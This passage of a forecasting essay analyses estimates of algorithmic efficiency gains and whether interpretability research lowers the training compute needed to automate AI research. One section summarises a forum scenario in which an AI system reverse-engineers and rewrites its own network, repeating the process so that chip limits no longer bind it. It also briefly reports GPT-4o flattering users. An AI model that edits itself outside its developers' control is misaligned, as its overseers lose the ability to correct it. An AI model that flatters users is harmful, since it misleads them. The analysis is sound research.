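The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them and draws a line through them. On data from 2023 to 2025, the median across capability levels is 16× per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60×. For the following year, the author expected roughly 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

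| Estimate | Factor a year | Range | What it covers | Years to save a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 | 1.5–64 on updated data | Pretraining, 2012–2023, judged by loss | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6 | 1–50 | Mostly pretraining, judged by many benchmarks | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 10 | 2–50 | All of training, a best guess | 2.0 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 for the year ahead | Catching up with capabilities that already exist, 2023–2025 | 1.1–1.7 |

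Part of the spread between estimates comes from how they treat post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Estimates that stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining leave out this gain, but those that include it may be too high, because reasoning models also use more compute for every answer. Relying on benchmarks also biases estimates upward, because developers tune later models to the tests.

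The larger part comes from the difference between matching an existing model and building the first of its kind. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. That is a thirtyfold gain only if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model, as most estimates do. The first laboratory to automate AI research will have no existing automated researcher to distil.

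A single dataset can produce almost the whole range of estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, or roughly 3-fold a year. The least compute a major developer needed to reach a low score fell 50-fold in about two years, or 7-fold a year. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. Meanwhile, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, which could by itself account for all of the improvement in the top score.

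Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools rates for training and for running models, partly because they are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also starts from several estimates near 3 or 4 times a year, but argues that the similarity is a coincidence. It attributes the falling cost of running models mostly to distillation. If so, that fall doesn't independently support the training estimates.

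No model has reached full automation, so the frontier rate applies to it. A rate of about 3 to 10 times a year seems reasonable for the near future. Once a model reaches full automation, the catch-up rate becomes useful for estimating how soon other developers could follow.

### What individual changes save

Even for the Transformer, the most studied change, estimates of the gain differ by a factor of ten. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compared training runs from the 2017 paper that introduced it. A basic Transformer matched the best older translation system using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. Another pair of runs showed a 52-fold gain. Ho and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to estimate a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute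 budgets.

A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. For each earlier word, it stores a set of numbers for each of many attention "heads" that work in parallel. Multi-query attention saves memory during text generation by storing one set that all the heads share, while latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, saves memory by storing a compressed version. When researchers trained a network of 165 million parameters with multi-query attention, they measured a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, which means essentially no gain. The original tests in 2019 also used mainly small models, at a time when memory was not a major concern, and the method's value became clear only as models grew.

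Multi-query attention therefore does more to lower the cost of running AI researchers than the cost of training them. But it does make reinforcement learning cheaper, because in that part of training the model generates the attempts at a task that it learns from.

In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many sub-networks, and a small router sends each word to only one or two of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word. Sanderson and colleagues derive a gain of about 7 from Google's Switch Transformer, which had 7 billion parameters but needed no more operations per word than an ordinary network with 200 million. An early mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek, with 16 billion parameters, matched Meta's LLaMA 2 7B using 40 per cent of the compute, a gain of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of only 2. Scale may explain some of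 the disagreement, because Sanderson and colleagues expect the largest benefits above 10²³ FLOP. All the parameters still have to fit in memory, so the technique suits developers with many connected chips.

Sparse attention compares each word with fewer of the earlier words. The work in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, n², while in a sparse version from OpenAI in 2019 it grows with n√n. For a text of 10,000 words, that means a million comparisons instead of a hundred million. The sparse model matched the best earlier one with a gain of only about 4.8, because attention is only part of the work. Sanderson and colleagues derive a figure of 7 for a 2025 design. Other researchers found that for texts of up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), denser attention improves results more efficiently than a larger model with sparser attention does. The technique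 therefore helps mainly with long texts, such as the records of an AI agent that has been working for hours.

The optimiser is the rule by which training changes a network's parameters after each batch of data. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, replacing the simplest rule with Adam, the long-time standard, gave a gain of less than a factor of 2, which stayed about the same for larger networks. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each block of parameters as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. When Keller Jordan and others introduced Muon in October 2024, it cut the time to train a network of 124 million parameters from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26.

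Low-precision training stores each number in fewer bits. With 8 bits instead of 16, a chip moves half as much data and can perform about twice as many operations a second. This saves time, energy and money, so a laboratory can afford the run sooner, but a bound stated in FLOP stays the same because the number of operations doesn't change.

DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, combined latent attention, a mixture of experts and low-precision training. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, took 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips. It isn't possible to tell how much of this elevenfold difference came from each technique, because the two companies also used different data, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

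### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Jordan set up in 2024, shows how small gains accumulate. Participants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a fixed loss in the least time. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. A newer way of encoding the positions of words and a better learning rate cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and Muon then cut it to 24.9. After more than a dozen further records, the time was just under 3 minutes in January 2025.

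Each record in this series beat the previous one by a factor of at most 1.5, but together they produced a fifteenfold gain. People made these gains in less than eight months, a pace that would bring more than a fiftyfold gain in a full year, close to MIRI's top figure. Cunningham and colleagues' figure for reaching the loss of GPT-2 is only about 2.5 times a year. Both can be right, because the participants were applying years of accumulated ideas to a target that few people had tried to optimise for before, so their pace is weak evidence of what the field can do every year.

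Participants have to use the same dataset, so none of the gain comes from better data. But because runs are timed, software that performs the same operations faster also counts, so the fifteenfold gain is larger than the saving in FLOP. The original run also took less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than ten million times less than Grok 4's, and a technique that works at that size may not help at the frontier. Muon does work at large scale, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. However, the gain there could be quite different from 1.26.

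### Gains that grow with compute

Two groups have directly tested whether gains depend on scale. At the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, Sanderson, Henry Josephson and others trained a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They switched techniques on and off and measured how much compute each one saved in reaching the same loss, as Josephson (2025) describes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI.

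Three techniques helped even at this size: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range; rotary embeddings, which encode word positions; and FlashAttention, which computes attention faster. Together they gave a gain of about 3.5. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so its share of the gain may not lower a bound measured in FLOP. Techniques that the group had classified as dependent on large compute gave no benefit or made the small network worse. In a second experiment with a larger network, these techniques matched the baseline.

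Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. The group's experiments alone can't support so strong a claim. Matching the baseline doesn't show an improvement over it, and the networks covered a narrow range of sizes. The largest gains, from the Transformer and the mixture of experts, come from published papers rather than the group's tests.

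Gundlach and colleagues varied model size more systematically. They trained LSTMs and Transformers from about 1.6 million up to 20 or 30 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for each size, and compared how quickly loss fell as compute grew. They built two Transformers, a modern one and a "retro" one without four of the main improvements made since 2017. Loss fell at nearly the same rate for both, so those improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. It needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

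The compute-equivalent gain keeps growing because loss falls faster with compute under the new architecture. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−p) with the old architecture and to C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. The gain is then proportional to C^(1 − p/q). If p were 0.06 and q were 0.09, the gain would grow with the cube root of compute, so a thousand times more compute would make it ten times larger.

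Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. Developers had been following a 2020 rule from OpenAI that made models too large for their data, until DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022. Everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88 per cent of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on compute. The residual method had given 22,000 for roughly the same years. At very small scales, Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for data and other techniques they didn't test.

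Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result assumes the curves hold for another five orders of magnitude. Figures from an earlier version of the paper implied a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Although that is a larger budget, the change shows how sensitive the result is to the fit. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage. The observational data don't settle the matter, because when Ho and colleagues let the scaling exponents vary in their 2024 study, the alternative equations predicted new results about as well as their preferred one.

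If gains depend on scale, they help large laboratories far more than anyone with few chips. For example, a technique might save nothing up to 10²² FLOP and then double its saving with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP the saving would be a factor of 16, so a laboratory could replace that run with one of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A university group limited to 10²² FLOP would get no benefit in its own runs and would still have far too little compute for the laboratory's reduced run. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a decade of algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP improved efficiency by a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that chips would have gained from Moore's law.

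*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as efficiency rises, governments will have to keep lowering the compute thresholds above which they monitor training, until even small clusters can produce dangerous models. Efficiency gains that depend on scale would slow this process, although distillation from large models might still allow small clusters to produce dangerous ones.

They also make the yearly rate depend on growth in compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Some of the algorithmic progress that researchers measured over that period may have been the same few ideas producing larger gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative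 to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who assumes that training runs will stop growing should therefore also use a lower rate of algorithmic progress.

### Better algorithms or better data?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that developers have gained far more from better training data than from better architectures or optimisers. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions, which are close to what benchmarks measure. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which is around a billion dollars each and, as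 far as he can tell, comes mostly from AI laboratories.

He admits that this rests on experience and calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes". To test it, he proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public dataset, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText to the OLMo-2 recipe and UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

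This is good evidence for Millidge's view at small scale, but part of the advantage for data comes from the choice of test. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice questions in English, and recent datasets select for the kind of text that helps with them. The Pile, which added patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, even though code is useful for automating AI research. Small models also have little room to store information, so careful data selection matters more for them than for a frontier model. Better recipes often helped by letting laboratories train much larger models without the process breaking down, and a test with 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit.

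Patel and Han's yearly figures are low. Data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.51 a year and recipes by 1.24, but upgrading both gave only 1.57. Over six years that comes to about 15, a third of the product of the separate gains. The gains overlap, as they do in the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues. A gain of 3.7 from six years of recipes also looks small next to the NanoGPT speedrun's 15-fold gain on a fixed dataset. The speedrun measures training time and lets people tune everything to one tiny model, while published recipes are meant for larger models.

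A saving from better data lowers a compute bound as much as an equal saving from a better architecture, provided that the data cover the abilities the event requires. That condition is hard to meet for full automation. Developers can buy or generate millions of mathematics problems with known answers, but they have no comparable supply of examples in which someone chose a research question and found out years later that it was a good one. If most measured progress came from data aimed at benchmarks, the bound for AI research may be falling more slowly than the yearly rates suggest. Data from human experts are also an outside input, so a forecaster who has defined the event as self-sustaining acceleration can't assume that experts will keep supplying them.

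### How far efficiency can still rise

Some gains happen only once. After Chinchilla, developers knew roughly how to divide compute between parameters and data, so they can't make that improvement again. They can reduce numerical precision from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, but not much further. Patel and Han point out that most of their datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, so better filtering can only draw on a finite stock of data. Synthetic data might extend that stock, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

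Large improvements are rare. The move to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, from all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed, and nothing comparable has replaced it since 2017. Another such improvement, perhaps prompted by interpretability research, could lower the bound more than years of small ones. But it might look unimpressive in small experiments, as several techniques did in Chicago, so a laboratory could drop the idea.

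Mertens and colleagues found that, after adjusting for release date, a developer's most efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times more out of their compute than its least efficient ones (at the 10th). If laboratories could make every model as efficient as their best, they would gain a good deal without any new ideas. But much of this spread probably reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for mathematics or multiple-choice tests will look efficient on them. On a mathematics benchmark, the same spread was 186-fold.

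Carlsmith's best guess implies that a human upbringing takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the bound of 10²⁹ FLOP in one of the earlier examples leaves room for a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. But it isn't clear that recent progress is bringing models closer to human efficiency. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. If he is right, today's trend could end well before models learn as efficiently as people do.

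Rates of 3 and 10 times per year lower the bound by factors of 9 and 100 over two years, a wide but usable range. Over ten years, the factors are 59,000 and ten billion. The higher rate would reduce a bound of 10²⁹ FLOP to 10¹⁹, which is a hundred thousand times less than a human upbringing and about as much as Karpathy's 45-minute run on eight chips. A forecaster should assume that the rate declines long before that point.

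## Judging how much interpretability research could lower the bound

Most efficiency gains so far came from people trying changes and keeping the ones that worked. Interpretability offers another way to find them, because someone who knows what a network computes might be able to build one that does the same thing with less compute. The idea is plausible, but the measured savings are small, and in the best-known cases other researchers were close to similar designs without interpretability.

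Understanding a network could lead to a cheaper one in four ways:

1. Researchers find a mechanism that a network relies on, and design a new architecture that performs it with less work.
2. They find parts of a network that do nothing useful, and build the next one without them.
3. They find which training data produced an ability, and leave out the rest.
4. An AI system reads its own network, or its successor's, and edits it directly instead of training a new one.

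Removing useless parts from a finished network reduces the compute needed to run it, but not the compute already used to train it. The bound on training compute falls only if the finding also applies to the next training run. If 30 per cent of a network's operations turned out to be useless and the next run could leave them out, that run would need 70 per cent of the compute, a 1.4-fold gain. A tenfold gain would require 90 per cent of the operations to be useless.

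Knowing which data matter might save more compute, because better data brought larger gains than better recipes in Patel and Han's small-scale tests. But developers can already judge a dataset without interpretability, by training a small model on it and testing the result. Interpretability would help where that method fails, for instance with abilities that appear only in large models, which may include choosing good research questions.

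Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an essay on an AI-safety forum, suggests that developers could adjust their fine-tuning much faster if a tool could reliably detect whether a network had learned a concept. That would mostly save trial runs, so the saving belongs under experimental compute, not in the training bound.

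### From induction heads to H3

An induction head is a mechanism inside a Transformer that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches another "Ms", the mechanism finds the earlier "Ms" and predicts "Okafor". It needs two layers of attention. The first tags each word with a copy of the word before it. The second compares the current word with these tags and outputs the word whose tag matches. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this kind of recall accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in the text it is reading.

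Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to work out what was wrong with a rival to attention. A state space model reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. After word i the summary is

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

where u_i is the new word and A and B are matrices. The work grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, much more slowly than in attention. But state space models were worse than Transformers at predicting text, and nobody knew whether the design was at fault or whether people had simply spent more effort on Transformers.

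Fu and colleagues gave small two-layer models two artificial tests. In the induction-head test, a model has to recall what followed a special symbol. In the recall test, it is given a string such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2. They also trained larger models, of about 125 million parameters, on web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity is better.

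| Design | Induction-head test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 (state space) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

"Hungry Hungry Hippos" concluded that existing state space models couldn't remember what came after a particular word or compare words across a text. It introduced a layer, H3, that does both. H3 uses one state space model to hold the last few words, a second to store a word for the rest of the text, and multiplications that act as gates between them. To remember that 3 follows b, for example, the layer stores the 3 only because the word before it was b, and releases it only when b appears again.

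On its own, H3 nearly matched the Transformer, and with two attention layers added it outperformed the Transformer. In a separate test, this hybrid reached the same perplexity after 10 billion tokens as a Transformer of equal size did after 15 billion. If the two use about the same compute per token, the compute-equivalent gain is 1.5.

Most of that gain probably comes from mixing a state space model with attention, which people were already doing before the work on induction heads. Gated State Spaces, an earlier design, failed the induction-head test almost completely, but it also beat the Transformer when given two attention layers. It lowered perplexity by 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the H3 hybrid, so about four fifths of the improvement came from the mixing. If recall gets credit for the remaining fifth, on a logarithmic scale, the gain of 1.5 shrinks to about 1.08. This figure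 is rough because the two results come from different datasets and a difference of 0.2 could be chance.

The recall diagnosis made a much larger difference to models without any attention, lowering their perplexity from 24.0 to 21.0. But a laboratory that can use attention gets no benefit from this improvement, because models with attention never had the recall problem. The tests also missed a weakness in pure H3 models. One with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while Transformers of the same size scored about 50.

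The design depended only partly on interpretability. Fu and colleagues credit Olsson's group with inspiring the tests, but they took the recall task from a 2016 paper and call their layer "loosely inspired by linear attention", an existing form of attention that needs less compute. They made training fast enough for larger models with a new algorithm for the chips, which was unrelated to induction heads. The hybrid also generates text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer, but this lowers inference compute, not the training bound.

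Later work continued to target recall. The paper on Hyena, an architecture that builds on H3, acknowledges researchers working on the "mechanistic understanding of Transformers", and *Zoology* (2023) is about measuring and improving recall in efficient language models. But according to Anthropic, all current frontier models are in the Transformer family, so H3 has not replaced attention at the frontier, although hybrids with similar layers may be in use.

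### Attention sinks and the gate

An attention head gives every earlier word a weight, and the weights must add up to one. When no earlier word is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first word. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023 and named it the attention sink.

The obvious remedy is to let a head output nothing, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a gate that allows this. Most of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. The gate multiplies the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1:

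Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Y is the output of attention, X is the network's representation of the current word, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut the share of attention going to the first word from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the gate added less than 2 per cent to the running time.

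Qiu and colleagues found the gate by search, although it looks like an example of an interpretability finding that led to a better architecture. They had noticed that an earlier design, which used gates to choose between attention heads, still did well when there was only one head to choose, which suggested that the gate itself was helping. They then compared more than 30 variants, with gates in five positions, and analysed the attention sink to explain why the best one worked.

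Qiu and colleagues' results also suggest that removing the sink was not the main reason for the better perplexity. When all the heads shared one gate, 30 per cent of attention still went to the first word, but the model got 85 per cent of the improvement. They attribute the benefit to the gate adding a non-linear step between two multiplications that could otherwise be merged into one, and to its shutting out information irrelevant to the current word. The sink seems to matter more when developers extend a model to texts far longer than its training texts. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary one.

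Qiu and colleagues don't state a saving in compute, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They trained an ordinary model of 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and again on 3.5 trillion, and its perplexity fell from 7.499 to 6.180. Adding the gate at 400 billion tokens lowered perplexity to 7.404. If the logarithm of perplexity falls linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, the gate helped as much as about 15 per cent more data would have at 400 billion tokens, and about 10 per cent more at 3.5 trillion. The larger model, a mixture of experts, improved more. The same slope would make its improvement equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much data, but there is no good reason to expect a mixture of experts to have the same slope.

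These figures do not count the benefit of more stable training. In one setting with a high learning rate, training broke down for the ordinary model but not for the gated one. A laboratory that avoids a failed frontier run saves far more than 15 per cent of that run's compute. But an existing kind of normalisation also prevented the breakdown, although it improved the results less.

The gate had more than one origin, so credit for it is harder to assign. According to Qiu and colleagues, Bondarenko and others had already used gates in 2023 to keep attention from concentrating so heavily, because the extreme values that came with this concentration made networks hard to run at low precision. The 2023 work did start from an analysis of what attention heads were doing. The Forgetting Transformer, another recent design, also gates the output of attention. Because several groups were approaching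 the same idea, it would probably have appeared around 2025 even if nobody had studied attention sinks.

The gate fits into any Transformer and adds almost no compute, so it could easily be in frontier models now. Outsiders can't tell, because developers of closed models rarely publish such details.

### An AI that edits its own network

The three routes through human researchers lower the compute needed for the next training run. If an AI system could edit its own network, it might not need another training run at all. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a forum post prompted by OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to interpret GPT-2, describes how this could happen:

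1. A laboratory trains a system that is better than people in most fields.
2. The system works out which algorithms its network has learned, perhaps over a couple of years.
3. It rewrites some or all of them as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about than billions of weights.
4. It improves the code, becomes more capable, and repeats the process.

In this scenario, the system needs only its own weights and "pen and paper", so neither scaling laws nor a shortage of chips would limit it. This is close to Yudkowsky's original seed AI, except that a laboratory trains the first version instead of writing its code by hand.

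Self-editing of this sort would hardly change the compute bound for full automation, because the scenario begins with a system that can already do research better than people, and somebody has to train that system by ordinary means. It would lower the bound for self-sustaining acceleration, because the usual estimates assume that each generation takes a full training run. If later generations needed almost no training, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle.

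Sceptics reply that trained networks are too opaque for this. A programmer can improve a sorting routine without knowing what it will sort, because code and data are separate. In a neural network, knowledge and reasoning are mixed together in the same weights. It's also hard to see how a system could predict a useful change to billions of weights without feedback from data, and getting that feedback is what training does.

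Testing an edit on a billion tokens takes a ten-thousandth of the data in a training run of ten trillion, so a system could test thousands of edits with the compute needed for one run. This weakens the objection that self-editing needs feedback. Finding edits worth testing is harder. Self-editing also saves compute only if it beats ordinary fine-tuning, which already changes the weights without a full training run and doesn't require anyone to understand them.

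The post expresses the most doubt about whether the rewritten algorithms would run efficiently on existing hardware, since chips already perform the matrix multiplications in neural networks very well. That doubt seems right for most of what a network does, but not for arithmetic, where a large model uses billions of operations on a sum that a calculator does in one. But laboratories can already give a model a calculator, a search engine or an equation solver without reading its weights. The easiest compute savings from replacing networks with algorithms may therefore be ones that laboratories already have.

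*Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, a summary of a talk at MIT, points out that knowing an advanced system's weights isn't enough to predict what it will do, because it will do much of its thinking by interacting with the world, for example by writing notes and running programs. The speaker therefore doubts that interpretability will make such systems safe, but the problem applies equally to a system trying to predict how an edit will change its own behaviour.

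AI systems might also redesign themselves without understanding how they work. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, a 2021 post, predicts that automated search will take over the design of architectures and learning rules, just as learned features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision. Interpretability would then fall behind, because the networks would change faster than people could study them. If that happened, the bound could fall quickly without interpretability contributing to it. A commenter disagrees that such networks would be harder to read, because their parts would still have to exchange information in forms that other parts can use.

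### The dispute over capability gains

Much of the public argument about how interpretability affects capabilities comes from AI-safety researchers who were deciding whether to publish their work. They worried that it would help companies build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. A compute estimate depends only on how likely and how large that effect is, not on whether it would be good or bad.

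*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 as the first real example of the problem. Its author doubts that H3 or Hyena will ever become the leading architecture, but thinks they show that understanding networks leads to improvements. One of the researchers behind the publishing essay replied that people had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as he knew, none had been used in the best models or kept working at larger scale.

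The publishing essay itself finds that interpretability has led to "very few capability gains", and that most advances came from broad insights combined with trial and error. It could point to no attempt to make a network easier to interpret that had also made it more efficient. Stephen Casper, a researcher consulted for the essay, adds that many methods that make networks easier to understand also make them perform worse.

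That was the position soon after H3, but not everyone accepts it today. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a Stanford researcher in the field, argues that critics overlook many successes. His examples include a 2013 method for visualising image networks, which its inventors used to build the best image classifier of the time, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved Transformers for images. He also credits induction heads with leading to better state space models, including H3 and the later BASED.

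Potts defines interpretability much more broadly than the forum writers do, as any careful study of how networks learn and behave, even informal study. Under that definition, interpretability produced the better methods of encoding word positions that let models handle very long texts. There is a good case for this, because researchers noticed a specific weakness in the old encodings that extra compute would not have fixed. But nearly all AI research involves some analysis of this kind, so a forecaster who uses this definition cannot separate interpretability from ordinary progress.

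Even giving interpretability research full credit for such cases wouldn't change the estimate much. Rotary embeddings, one of the newer ways to encode positions, accounted for only part of a modest gain in the University of Chicago tests.

Potts also concedes a counterexample. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no study of the model's internals contributed. If interpretability couldn't add much to fixing one obvious fault in a model that OpenAI fully controlled, it probably wasn't reducing training compute by much at the time.

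The better argument for a large effect is that past gains were small because the field is immature. One contributor to the publishing essay suggests a demanding standard, which is to understand language models well enough to write an ordinary program by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expects this understanding to bring enormous gains, because people found today's architectures mostly by guesswork and have no reason to think those architectures are near the limit. Neel Nanda, another contributor, also thinks interpretability has had little effect on either safety or capabilities because researchers aren't yet good at it.

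This argument would explain the lack of gains equally well if no gains were ever going to come. Forecasters can test it by watching for intermediate results. If the field is merely immature, its findings should lead to architectures that keep their advantage in large training runs well before anyone writes GPT-2 by hand.

The essay also argues that a few research findings account for most of the impact. Its example is superposition, in which networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. The essay speculates that a breakthrough there might lead to an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute Transformers do. Nobody has derived that figure from an experiment. Still, a record of small gains is little help in estimating the chance of a rare large one, and a single architecture can matter more than all the other findings of its decade, as the Transformer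 did.

### A rule for crediting interpretability

Interpretability should get credit only for the saving beyond what researchers would have found without it by the same date. As a formula:

credit at date T = (efficiency gain by T with interpretability) / (efficiency gain by T without it)

Suppose an interpretability team finds a change in 2027 that halves the compute needed for a given capability, and ordinary trial and error would have found it in 2028. Interpretability research gets credit for a factor of 2 in 2027, but for no reduction from 2028 onward. The finding could bring full automation forward if automation was already close. It wouldn't affect an estimate of the bound in 2030 unless the head start led to something else that lowered the bound.

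Researchers often make the same discovery at about the same time. A commenter on the 2021 post describes finding improvements to the methods in three published papers, which the authors had missed because they didn't fully understand why the methods worked. One of these methods calculates two gradients, or directions of improvement, at each training step, and uses the first only to find the second. The commenter used both, with almost no extra computation. Another group published the same improvement within months and had probably thought of it first. Understanding the method led to a better one, but the field would have had it at about the same time without the commenter.

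For H3, the rule points to a factor of at most about 1.08 over other hybrids available in 2022. For gated attention, it points to a factor close to 1, because the search that found the gate didn't depend on the study of attention sinks. Both figures are for pretraining loss on small or medium-sized models, so the effect at the frontier could be larger or smaller.

There is no accepted measurement of how much compute interpretability has saved across the field. Measuring it would take an experiment in which two teams get equally skilled researchers and the same chips and time, but only one team may look inside the networks. Comparing the best training recipe from each team would show directly how much compute interpretability saved. The teams need equal resources because interpretability takes up researchers and compute that could otherwise go into trial and error. Adding up success stories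 instead will overstate the benefit, because they leave out the improvements that the same people would have made with other methods.

The yearly rates of algorithmic progress already include the past contribution of interpretability research, so a forecaster who multiplies one of them by a separate factor for interpretability counts that contribution twice. A further correction is justified only if interpretability contributes more than it did in the past.

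Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency triples every year and that interpretability accounts for 5 per cent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If its contribution tripled while everything else stayed the same, the yearly factor would rise from 3 to 3^1.1, or about 3.35. After two years, the bound would be lower by an extra factor of 1.25. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the original rate and far smaller than the uncertainty about the threshold for full automation.

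The central estimate of the training bound needs no extra correction for interpretability, but a forecaster should extend the range downward to allow for a discovery on the scale of the Transformer that trial and error would have missed for years. The evidence doesn't support a precise probability for such a discovery, but it would lower the bound so much that even a chance of a few per cent is worth including.

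Automation could make interpretability more worthwhile relative to trial and error. Automated researchers would speed up both, but each trial needs chips, while reading a trained network mostly needs labour. A laboratory with many automated researchers but too few chips would have good reason to assign more of those researchers to interpretability, even if human researchers had found it a poor use of their time.

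## Adding the compute that research itself consumes

The estimates so far cover a single training run with a known recipe. Finding that recipe takes trial runs, many of which yield nothing useful, and AI systems that do the research also need chips to run on. A laboratory with only enough compute for the final run would therefore fall well short of full automation. The size of the shortfall depends on how much compute research uses and whether a large supply of AI labour could make up for having less compute.

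### What laboratories spend on experiments

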